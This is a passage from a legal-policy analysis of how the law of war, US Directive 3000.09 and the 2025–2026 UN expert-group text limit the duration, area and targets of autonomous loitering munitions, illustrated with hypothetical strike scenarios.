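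The officer cannot verify the target vehicle, because nobody knows which vehicle the munition will hit. The officer therefore has to check the road and the weapon, and needs to know which vehicles use the road in the afternoon, how the software responds to each, and whether dust or low sun interferes with the camera. The information must also be recent. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also works on the law of war, writes that the parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground. The ICRC wants attackers to keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

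The officer also has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Suppose a strike in the fields would cause 0.1 civilian casualties on average and a strike in the hamlet would cause four. If a carrier is equally likely to be anywhere on the road, the average for the mission is 0.49 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 4). Suppose also that the officer would consider more than one expected casualty excessive for one carrier. The law sets no such numerical limit, and these figures are only illustrative, but they show a difference between the American and ICRC approaches.

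The United States asks whether the risk of civilian casualties from activating the weapon is excessive. An officer who averaged the risk over the whole road could conclude that 0.49 expected civilian casualties is acceptable. The ICRC requires every possible strike to comply with the law, anywhere in the area and at any time during the period, whatever triggers it. A strike in the hamlet, with four expected casualties, would not comply, so the officer would have to exclude the hamlet from the search area.

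In this case the American approach should lead to the same result, because the United States also wants commanders to take further feasible precautions when the risk is not excessive, and redrawing the boundary has few drawbacks. The two approaches would lead to different results if the enemy kept most of its carriers in the hamlet. Excluding the hamlet would then defeat the purpose of the mission, and the officer would have a strong incentive to rely on the average.

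Indirect harm also counts if the officer could reasonably foresee it, and the ICRC sets no limit on how far away or how much later it may occur. For example, if the carrier burns on the only bridge in the district, ambulances may be unable to cross for days.

### Choosing the weapon

Attackers must also take feasible precautions in their choice of weapon. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. Suppose the force also has a Harop, whose operator could look at the carrier before the dive. If the video link is likely to work over this road, the officer may have to use the Harop.

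The United States points out that an autonomous weapon that attacks only enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminate than a marked minefield or artillery fire on the same ground, and that using it could then count as a precaution in itself. This is compatible with the ICRC's argument, because both depend on what other weapons the force has available. An officer whose only alternative is to shell the road has a much better case for using the autonomous munition than one who could send an operator-guided drone.

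Article 57 also requires an attacker choosing between several targets that offer a similar military advantage to select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. This duty is hard to fulfil with a munition that dives on the first match. If one carrier is in the hamlet and an identical one is in a field two kilometres away, the munition will hit whichever it reaches first. The officer can fulfil the duty only by setting the boundary, before knowing where either carrier will be.

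### When the attack begins

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but does not specify when an attack begins or ends. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, but for the munition, the possible times that SIPRI discusses are more than an hour apart.

| Time | Event | Reason to treat it as the start |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | Staff enter the target profile, area and duration | People settle what the munition may strike |
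| 14:00 | The officer activates the munition | It needs no further human action |
| 14:10 | The munition reaches the road and starts searching | Anything on the road that matches is in danger |
| 15:20 | The munition selects a carrier and dives | One particular vehicle is in danger |

The ICRC treats each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target as an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. It reasons that only people can make the required legal assessments, and that they must make them before activation because the weapon then acts on its own. It also cites the 1996 protocol on mines, under which rules that normally govern attacks apply as soon as a soldier lays a mine.

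The argument from human judgment is strongest for a weapon that nobody can supervise. If an operator could still veto the strike at 15:20, the operator could also assess it then, so the need for human judgment would not by itself mean that the attack started at 14:00.

The United States has argued that the rules govern attacks, not the firing or activation of weapons. In its view, a single firing might be only one part of an attack, and activation might not be an attack at all. One of its examples is an active protection system, which shoots down incoming projectiles. A crew may leave such a system on for a whole patrol during which nobody fires at them, and it would be odd to call the whole patrol an attack. The ICRC's account avoids this result, since there is no attack unless the system engages something. But it also implies, oddly, that the officer cannot know at 14:00 whether an attack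 has begun.

The dispute changes little about the planning duties. Even if the attack started at 15:20, the officer planned it and decided on it before 14:00, and the United States agrees that the duties fall on people, not machines. The dispute matters more to those who think software could one day carry out part of the legal assessment. SIPRI reports that some states and experts regard this as a technical question about the software's reliability. If they are right, software could make an assessment at 15:20 without any person involved, which the ICRC's view of human judgment rules out.

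### One strike or the whole operation

States also disagree about how much counts as one attack. The ICRC cites Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom for the view that an attacker should assess military advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The American law of war manual takes a similar view.

The ICRC accepts that a force may weigh each strike in light of what the whole attack is meant to achieve, provided that the attack is a finite event with defined limits and the strikes are related. For example, a force may assess loitering munition strikes on enemy radars this way if they are part of a larger air attack on the enemy's air defences. But if a munition searches a road for any carrier for two hours, with no connection to another operation, the force must justify the strike by the value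 of that carrier alone.

The ten states' statements concern military advantage and do not settle how to add up civilian harm. To be consistent, a commander who counts the advantage of the whole operation should also count its expected harm, which can make the test stricter. If each two-hour mission has a 4% chance of meeting a civilian lookalike, the officer who launches one may reasonably regard the risk as small. But a headquarters that orders 50 such missions should expect them to meet about two lookalikes, and the chance of meeting at least one is about 87%.

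For weapons that a user can contact after launch, it also matters where one attack ends and another begins. SIPRI suggests that a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, while an attack suspended and then resumed may not. If the officer sent the munition a different target profile at 15:00, it would be hard to describe what followed as the attack he had assessed at 14:00.

### If nobody is watching

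Under Article 57, a party must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that it would hit something other than a military objective, or that it may cause excessive civilian harm. Suppose a family stops beside a carrier at 15:15. If nobody sees them, nothing has become apparent, and on a narrow reading the duty never arises. That reading would let a force reduce its obligations by making sure it knew less, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care in the same article.

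Some states and experts read the duty of constant care as requiring users to supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to intervene. SIPRI attributes this reading to Venezuela and to a joint paper by a group of states including Austria, Brazil and Germany. It also cites Jeffrey Thurnher, an American military lawyer, who argues that the principle of precautions may restrict autonomous weapons more than distinction or proportionality does.

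The ICRC's answer is similar but more qualified. It holds that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel the attack continues after launch. Designers should therefore make weapons that a user can monitor and deactivate in time. A weapon that does not allow this must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup, so that it stops working when it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC treats the timer as a fallback for weapons that nobody can supervise, but does not claim that every unwatched launch is unlawful.

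Opponents reply that precautions need only be feasible. They argue that if the duty to cancel required a recall link on every weapon, ordinary fire-and-forget missiles might become unlawful. They also question how much a human supervisor adds when weapons fight at machine speed. The United States and the United Kingdom have pointed to automated air defences, which in some conditions may be better able than people to take precautions.

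Fire-and-forget missiles are a good argument against an absolute rule, but they do less to justify the two-hour search, because they usually fly for seconds or minutes towards a target that somebody has picked. The argument about speed applies to incoming rockets but hardly to a munition that circles for over an hour before it finds anything.

SIPRI notes that the feasibility argument leaves open when feasibility is judged, since "at the time" could mean the moment of activation or the moment when the weapon reaches the target area. By 15:15 the officer can do nothing for the family, so cancelling is not feasible. At 14:00, however, he might have chosen a munition with a camera and a link. In the ICRC's view, an attacker must consider what another weapon would have made feasible, so the officer cannot use his inability to cancel as an excuse, because that inability results from his own choice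 of weapon.

Under this reasoning, it still matters whether an officer had no alternative or ignored one. If the enemy jams every link in the district, supervision may be impossible whichever weapon he picks, and his lawful options may be to launch without supervision or not to launch. If a link would have worked but the force preferred to save money or operators, the claim that supervision was not feasible is much weaker. The harder case is a poor army whose only munitions cannot be supervised after launch. The duty concerns what is practicable for that army, and Article 57 does not obviously oblige a state to buy better weapons.

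### Türkiye's statement on constant control

The same disagreement came up at the end of the treaty talks in September 2026. The group had begun a new round of work on a text about autonomous weapons two years earlier. In 2025 its chair asked whether people could in some situations exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

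Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's representative said that references to control and human judgment neither create legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law nor require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later United Nations transcript.

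Türkiye added that, as a state not party to Additional Protocol I, it read "must" in the text as reflecting only each state's existing obligations. It did not accept that the wording reflected settled customary law. It also read one paragraph as permitting autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and gave self-protection and navigation as examples.

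Türkiye's statement rules out only a requirement for constant direct control at every phase, which the ICRC does not ask for either. The ICRC asks for effective supervision and timely intervention as far as these are feasible. An officer who looked at the road every ten minutes and could call off the munition would be doing much more than the officer in the example, without exercising constant control. The statement does not settle whether the officer in the example is doing enough, because it does not specify what a person must know about the road before authorising the mission. It also reflects only one state's understanding of the text and does not bind the others.

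### Why the ICRC also wants civilians to be absent

According to the ICRC (2022), the purpose of limits on duration, area and scale is "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". On this view, the limits make it possible to judge an attack, but the person judging it may still decide against it. If an officer knows a village square extremely well and chooses a period of five minutes, the assessment would be reliable, and it could show that a strike would kill 20 people.

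This is why the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, in addition to limiting time and area. If no civilians are present, it is less serious if the facts change after launch or the software misinterprets its sensor data. The limits on time and area are still needed, because an area that is empty at 14:00 may not be empty at 16:00. In a working paper for the final session of the talks, the ICRC (2026) also wanted any future treaty to confine these weapons to military objectives by nature.

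The requirement that civilians be absent goes beyond Additional Protocol I, which allows an attack that will probably harm civilians as long as the harm is not excessive. The ICRC presents the requirement as part of a new treaty that would build on existing law, while the United States considers existing law comprehensive enough. An army could object that the stricter rule might lead it to shell a road that an autonomous munition would have attacked more precisely. The objection is serious if shelling is the only alternative, but a force that can send a supervised drone does not have to choose between shelling and an autonomous munition.

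### A bus that stops carrying soldiers

Now suppose the enemy moves its soldiers in a requisitioned city bus instead of troop carriers. At 14:00 a scout sees soldiers board it. The officer sets the munition's target profile to the shape of that bus model and activates the munition for two hours. At 14:30 the soldiers get off at their camp, and the driver turns back to pick up civilian passengers.

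The bus was a military objective by use while it carried the soldiers. After 14:30 it no longer contributes to military action, and destroying it offers no definite advantage, so it is a civilian object again. It might still qualify by purpose if the enemy intended to send it back for more troops, but the officer would need evidence of that intention. Article 52 requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that an object normally used by civilians is not a target. The munition's software cannot apply this presumption, because it may classify the vehicle as a bus with 99% confidence and still have no information about who is inside.

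If the munition is equally likely to find the bus at any point in the two hours, there is a 75% chance (90 of 120 minutes) that the strike comes after the soldiers have left. Under the ICRC's approach, the launch is unlawful because it is highly foreseeable that passengers will get off a bus. The American approach should lead to the same conclusion, since an officer who knows how long the journey takes cannot in good faith assume that the soldiers will stay on board until 16:00.

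A shorter limit would help here. If the journey to the camp takes at least 25 minutes, a munition that searches for ten minutes from 14:00 will find the bus only while the soldiers are on it. The officer would do better to base the duration on how long the relevant fact is likely to last than to choose a standard number of hours. But the area would also have to contain no other bus of that model, and the calculation would fail if the driver stopped early.

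A scout still watching at 14:30 would see the soldiers leave. It would then be apparent that the target was no longer lawful, and the officer would have to cancel the attack. Without a recall link, the officer could only wait for up to 90 minutes and hope that the munition did not find the bus. He would be in a worse position than an officer who knew nothing, because at 14:00 he chose a weapon he could not recall.

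Whether he had also committed a war crime would depend partly on his state of mind. SIPRI explains that the relevant treaties describe the mental element required for criminal responsibility in terms such as wilfulness, or knowledge and intent. A careless forecast about a bus could breach the law of attack without meeting that standard.

### A column of displaced people

In the troop carrier example, shelling begins at 15:00 in a town at one end of the road. By 15:10, several hundred people are leaving on foot, in cars and on tractors, and enemy carriers are driving among them.

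The carriers are still military objectives under Article 52, but a strike on them may now harm more civilians. The officer expected 0.1 casualties in the fields, where a carrier may now have families on both sides of it. If the enemy is deliberately using the families as a shield, it is violating Article 51, but the same article leaves the attacker's duties towards civilians in force. Some of the fleeing vehicles may also resemble the carriers closely enough to cause a false trigger.

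People walking at four kilometres an hour need two and a half hours to cover the ten kilometres. Most of them will still be on the road when the munition stops searching at 16:00, so they will be exposed to it for 50 minutes. If the munition had a recall link, anyone in the chain of command who learned of the column could have it called off, and Article 57 would require them to do so once the expected harm appeared excessive.

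Without a link, the legality of the launch depends on what the officer could foresee at 14:00 from what he knew and should have found out. The ICRC requires users to account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes, and the United States asks for a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time. If the enemy shelled the town without warning, in a district that had been quiet for months, the officer may have complied with the law even though the munition then killed people in the column. A launch can therefore be lawful even if it causes deaths that someone could have prevented with a different weapon.

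If the officer's own side fired the shells, however, the artillery plan would have existed before 14:00. Staff who had read it could have expected people to flee along the only road out of town, and could have set the munition to stop searching at 14:50.

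## Time and area limits in the United States directive and the United Nations text

Additional Protocol I does not limit how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. Two newer documents address both: a directive from the United States Department of Defense, and a text that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 4 September 2026. American forces have to follow the directive, but the Geneva text does not by itself bind any state.

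### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. Its general standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but it requires testing, training and doctrine to establish, among other things, that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

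Suppose a commander intends a loitering munition to strike radars inside a square twenty kilometres on a side within two hours. With one minute left, it detects a matching radar three minutes' flight away. It cannot complete the attack in time, so it must break off or, if it has a communications link, request input from its operator. The same applies to a nearby radar outside the square.

This requirement constrains design, since a weapon whose area limit determines only where it circles, as may be true of the Harpy, would not satisfy it. But the commander sets the limits, and the directive gives no maximum for either area or duration. A weapon that operates for nine hours over a whole district can therefore comply as fully as one that operates for ten minutes over an empty ridge.

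Compliance also depends only on the weapon's clock, its position and the commander's plan, so this rule does not require the weapon to turn away if civilians arrive.

The directive partly addresses this elsewhere, by defining an "unintended engagement" to include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike on the right radar can therefore count as unintended if it kills too many people nearby. The department has to design and test weapons to reduce the risk of such strikes, but only to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive gives no figure for that either.

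The directive does not define "engagement". If an engagement begins only when the weapon turns towards a target, a Harpy that has found nothing after two hours has not begun one, and the rule does not settle what should happen to the aircraft and its live warhead. On a more cautious reading, the search is part of the engagement, so the weapon must stop searching when its time is up.

### Which weapons avoid senior review

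An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they check that its design meets the time and area rule and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The directive exempts four groups from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
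- Supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by striking equipment in sudden or massed attacks.
- Supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels by striking equipment.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the time and area rule. But a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would qualify for the supervised defence exemption, even though supervision did not prevent Patriot's mistakes in 2003.

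The American directive does not cover mines, the weapons that can wait longest for a target. Its rule on time and area therefore does not apply to them, and separate rules about fences, guards and timers apply instead.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The rule on time and area still applies, but the senior reviewers then do not check that a weapon meets it.

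Tight limits on time and area can exempt a weapon from the review by making it count as semi-autonomous. A homing missile qualifies if its users' procedures maximise the probability that its seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets that an operator has selected. The obvious ways to do this are to keep the flight short and the search area small. In the earlier example of a ship lost from view, a crude missile's chance of finding the right ship first fell from 95% to 10% as the delay grew. The directive sets no minimum probability, so officials have to decide at what point in that range a missile stops being semi-autonomous.

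Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having policies for these weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. The criticism has some merit on time and area, because the directive is mainly about whether a weapon carries out the commander's intentions, and it leaves the soundness of those intentions to the law of war, training and rules of engagement. No department-wide policy can set a number of hours that suits both a desert and a market town, but the directive could have required commanders to base the duration on how long their information is likely to stay valid.

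### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public evidence of the American rules on time and area.

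The two articles disagree about how much the definitions need to change. The Just Security article would keep the existing ones and tighten them, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. The CSIS article would add a new definition that treats the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That proposal matters for limits on duration because software that manages many munitions could launch a second one when the first one's two hours run out, and a third after that. The search could continue all day even if each munition stayed within its limit, so a time limit would have to apply to the network as well.

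*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the US military also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing it publicly. The revised doctrine anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

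The doctrine raises concerns about the Dutch councils' argument in particular. If software also takes over parts of the wider targeting process, the person who sets the limits may be approving a mission that software proposed, based on a software estimate of who lives in the area.

### The United Nations draft of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) began drafting its text in 2024, with Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands as chair. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, recorded only provisional agreement, since nothing was final until states had agreed on everything.

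This draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also calls on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, so that users can anticipate and control those effects. The wider-loop argument relies on the same four limits.

Like the directive, the draft sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, but it gives the limits a different purpose. A commander who sends a weapon for nine hours over a district he knows little about may satisfy the American time and area rule, because the weapon does what he intends. He would not satisfy the December draft unless he could also anticipate what the weapon would do there. However, the draft is weaker in that its measures are only things that states "should" do.

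The limit on engagements applies to the scale of the operation rather than to each aircraft. Each Harpy can strike only once, but a commander who launches thirty has authorised up to thirty strikes.

Three other measures deal with what a weapon may do after launch. It should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. States should restrict it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects" to reduce the risk to civilians. They should make sure that someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

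Because of the words "and/or", a timer alone would satisfy the draft. Suppose a ceasefire begins three hours into a nine-hour mission. An operator with a recall link could stop the weapon at once, while a timer set for nine hours would let it keep operating for another six. But if the weapon had a recall link and no timer, it would stay active if jamming cut the link. The draft would let a state choose the cheaper safeguard, even though each protects against a different failure.

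The draft used the term "military objects" instead of the usual legal term, "military objectives". A city bus carrying soldiers is a military objective while they are on board, but few people would call it a military object. If the term is read in this narrower sense, the draft limited autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks, warships and air-defence radars.

### What changed before adoption

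On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus. The text was not yet public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Statements from the last weeks of the talks show part of what happened to the December measures, but they cannot replace the adopted wording.

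The chair explained a revised draft on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records the session. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch had already commented on the July draft, in *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal* (2026) respectively. Türkiye's statement, made hours before adoption, is the latest evidence on particular paragraphs.

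| Measure in the December draft | What later statements indicate |
|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | In the July draft, according to Human Rights Watch; Armenia welcomed its retention on 3 September |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Probably still there on 3 September |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Probably kept, since Türkiye interpreted a clause on mission parameters on the last day |
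| Deactivation "and/or" self-destruction | Probably in the July draft; later statements do not mention it |
| Defined perimeter | Probably gone by July |
| Restriction to military objects | Gone by July, according to the ICRC |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law | Removed by the chair on 3 September |

The evidence about the limits on time and area is indirect. The chair said that one measure on human control essentially followed the group's 2023 report and added what was needed to make it operational. In that report, the group had told states to limit, when necessary, the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, so his remark most likely refers to the same limits. But states kept changing the text until the evening of 4 September, so the adopted clause may be weaker than the one he described.

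The December draft combined the perimeter and the restriction to military objects in one measure, so they probably disappeared together. That draft had five measures on human control, and the ICRC referred to four in July.

The chair shortened the text in search of consensus by deleting the paragraph on manufacture. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implies a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but kept supporting the draft.

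Switzerland warned on the same day that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. It still welcomes the final report's characterisation of these weapons, its affirmation that legal compliance requires human control and judgment, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

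### A class of targets or a chosen group

Under the December draft, setting the parameters of a target did not take a weapon outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, so a state could not avoid all these measures by arguing that a person had set the weapon's limits. By September the definition was in paragraph 25, which also mentioned a "specific group of targets", and delegations wanted to know what that phrase meant.

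According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record shortly before adoption that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The chair added that if people choose only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system remains within the definition.

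For example, a weapon is autonomous if a commander sends it against any tank of one model in a valley. It may not be if he sends it against a column of ten tanks that scouts have followed all morning, even though software picks the individual tank in both cases. The chair did not state outright that choosing a specific group takes a weapon outside the definition, but his contrast between the two naturally implies it.

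The American directive makes almost the same distinction. It counts a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank. Both documents contradict the strongest version of the wider-loop argument. Under both, choosing a type of radar, an area and a number of hours does not count as selecting the target, although it may still be an exercise of human judgment.

The directive and the United Nations text differ on whether to classify a weapon by its intended use or by its abilities. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend it to engage. The chair recorded that the Geneva definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function.

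This makes the exception for specific groups hard to apply. A weapon that can search for any tank of a given model keeps that ability when a commander sends it after one known column. It is still autonomous if the classification depends on its capability, but if the classification depends on the commander's choice, the same weapon can be autonomous in one attack and not in another. The chair said only that the two sentences of the provision should be read together and consistently.

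### What the ICRC thought was missing

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. It wanted them to restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation of use, and to require supervision and timely intervention. In an August 2026 paper, it compared the July draft with much of that list. The ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty and urged states to keep its definition, prohibitions and measures on human control. It also said two omissions significantly undermined the text.

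The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed banning those designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition in the Mine Ban Treaty. It was concerned about the risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers, and about police forces, armed groups and criminals acquiring such weapons. A military commander's time limit would not restrain these other users.

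The other omission was the restriction to military objectives by nature, which the ICRC wanted to restore. Unlike limits on time and area, this restriction excludes the targets whose status is most likely to change after launch, such as a requisitioned bus.

The chair mentioned neither proposal when he summarised the adopted elements a week after the session. States that had already found the July text too demanding were unlikely to accept either proposal.

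### Negotiations or more discussion

The experts' report recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference, due in November 2026, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, states agreed that the work should go on but differed about its aim.

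Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that more deliberation would not settle the outstanding issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under that position, national policy would set every limit on time and area, as the American directive already does for American forces.

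Britain and China took positions between these. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report and could win broad support. China supported continuing to develop rules and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. Neither asked for immediate treaty negotiations at that meeting. Türkiye had already opposed using the text as a step towards a binding instrument. The United States, which regards existing law as comprehensive enough, had also resisted new obligations.

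Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 are parties to the convention, about 55% of its 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block a negotiating mandate. Further discussion alone would leave the agreed limits as guidance.

### A Harpy mission under both documents

Suppose an American force owned the Harpy and planned to send one without a datalink to search a district for one type of air-defence radar. The aircraft has fuel for nine hours, and the district contains several villages.

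| Event after launch | American directive | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| A matching radar transmits from outside the area | The Harpy must not attack it | The perimeter should prevent an attack |
| The planned time runs out | The Harpy must not complete a strike | The mission should have a time limit |
| The radar moves beside houses inside the area | No automatic stop | No automatic stop |
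| A ceasefire begins | No general requirement for a recall link | A timer would be enough |

The directive would matter most before the force received the aircraft. In this role the Harpy selects its own targets, attacks instead of defending and has no supervisor, so it would need senior review unless the deputy secretary waived the review. Engineers would probably have to add a timer, since IAI advertises none. They would also have to make the software reject signals from outside the boundary, and both changes would make the weapon less dangerous.

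They would not help if the radar crew moved beside a village during the search. A commander who intended a nine-hour search of the whole district would get one. The directive includes a principle that people should be able to deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour, but the principle applies to AI capabilities, and a Harpy running on fixed rules may not count as one. Even if it did, diving on the right type of radar is what its designers intended, so the behaviour would not be unintended.

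Under the December draft, the officer should choose a duration and area that let him anticipate the effects. If he knows that radar crews in the district move every few hours and often stop near houses, nine hours is too long, and he should shorten the search or exclude the villages. The draft would give his legal adviser a clearer reason to object than the directive's time and area rule does, though it would not provide a way to stop the aircraft after launch.

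Dropping the restriction to military objects would hardly affect this mission, because an air-defence radar is military by nature. It would matter if the officer added a radar that also guides airliners. The December draft would probably have kept that radar off the list, but without the restriction the officer would have to decide under the ordinary law of attack whether the radar's military use justified the danger to passengers.

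Suppose instead that analysts have followed one missile battery for weeks, and the officer sends the Harpy to find that battery's radar. Under the directive, the mission might then count as semi-autonomous if the search area was small enough to contain only that radar, and the time and area rule would still apply. The Harpy might fall outside the Geneva text's definition, and then none of the agreed measures would apply. Yet a second radar of the same type could move into the area after launch, and the seeker could not distinguish it from the intended target.
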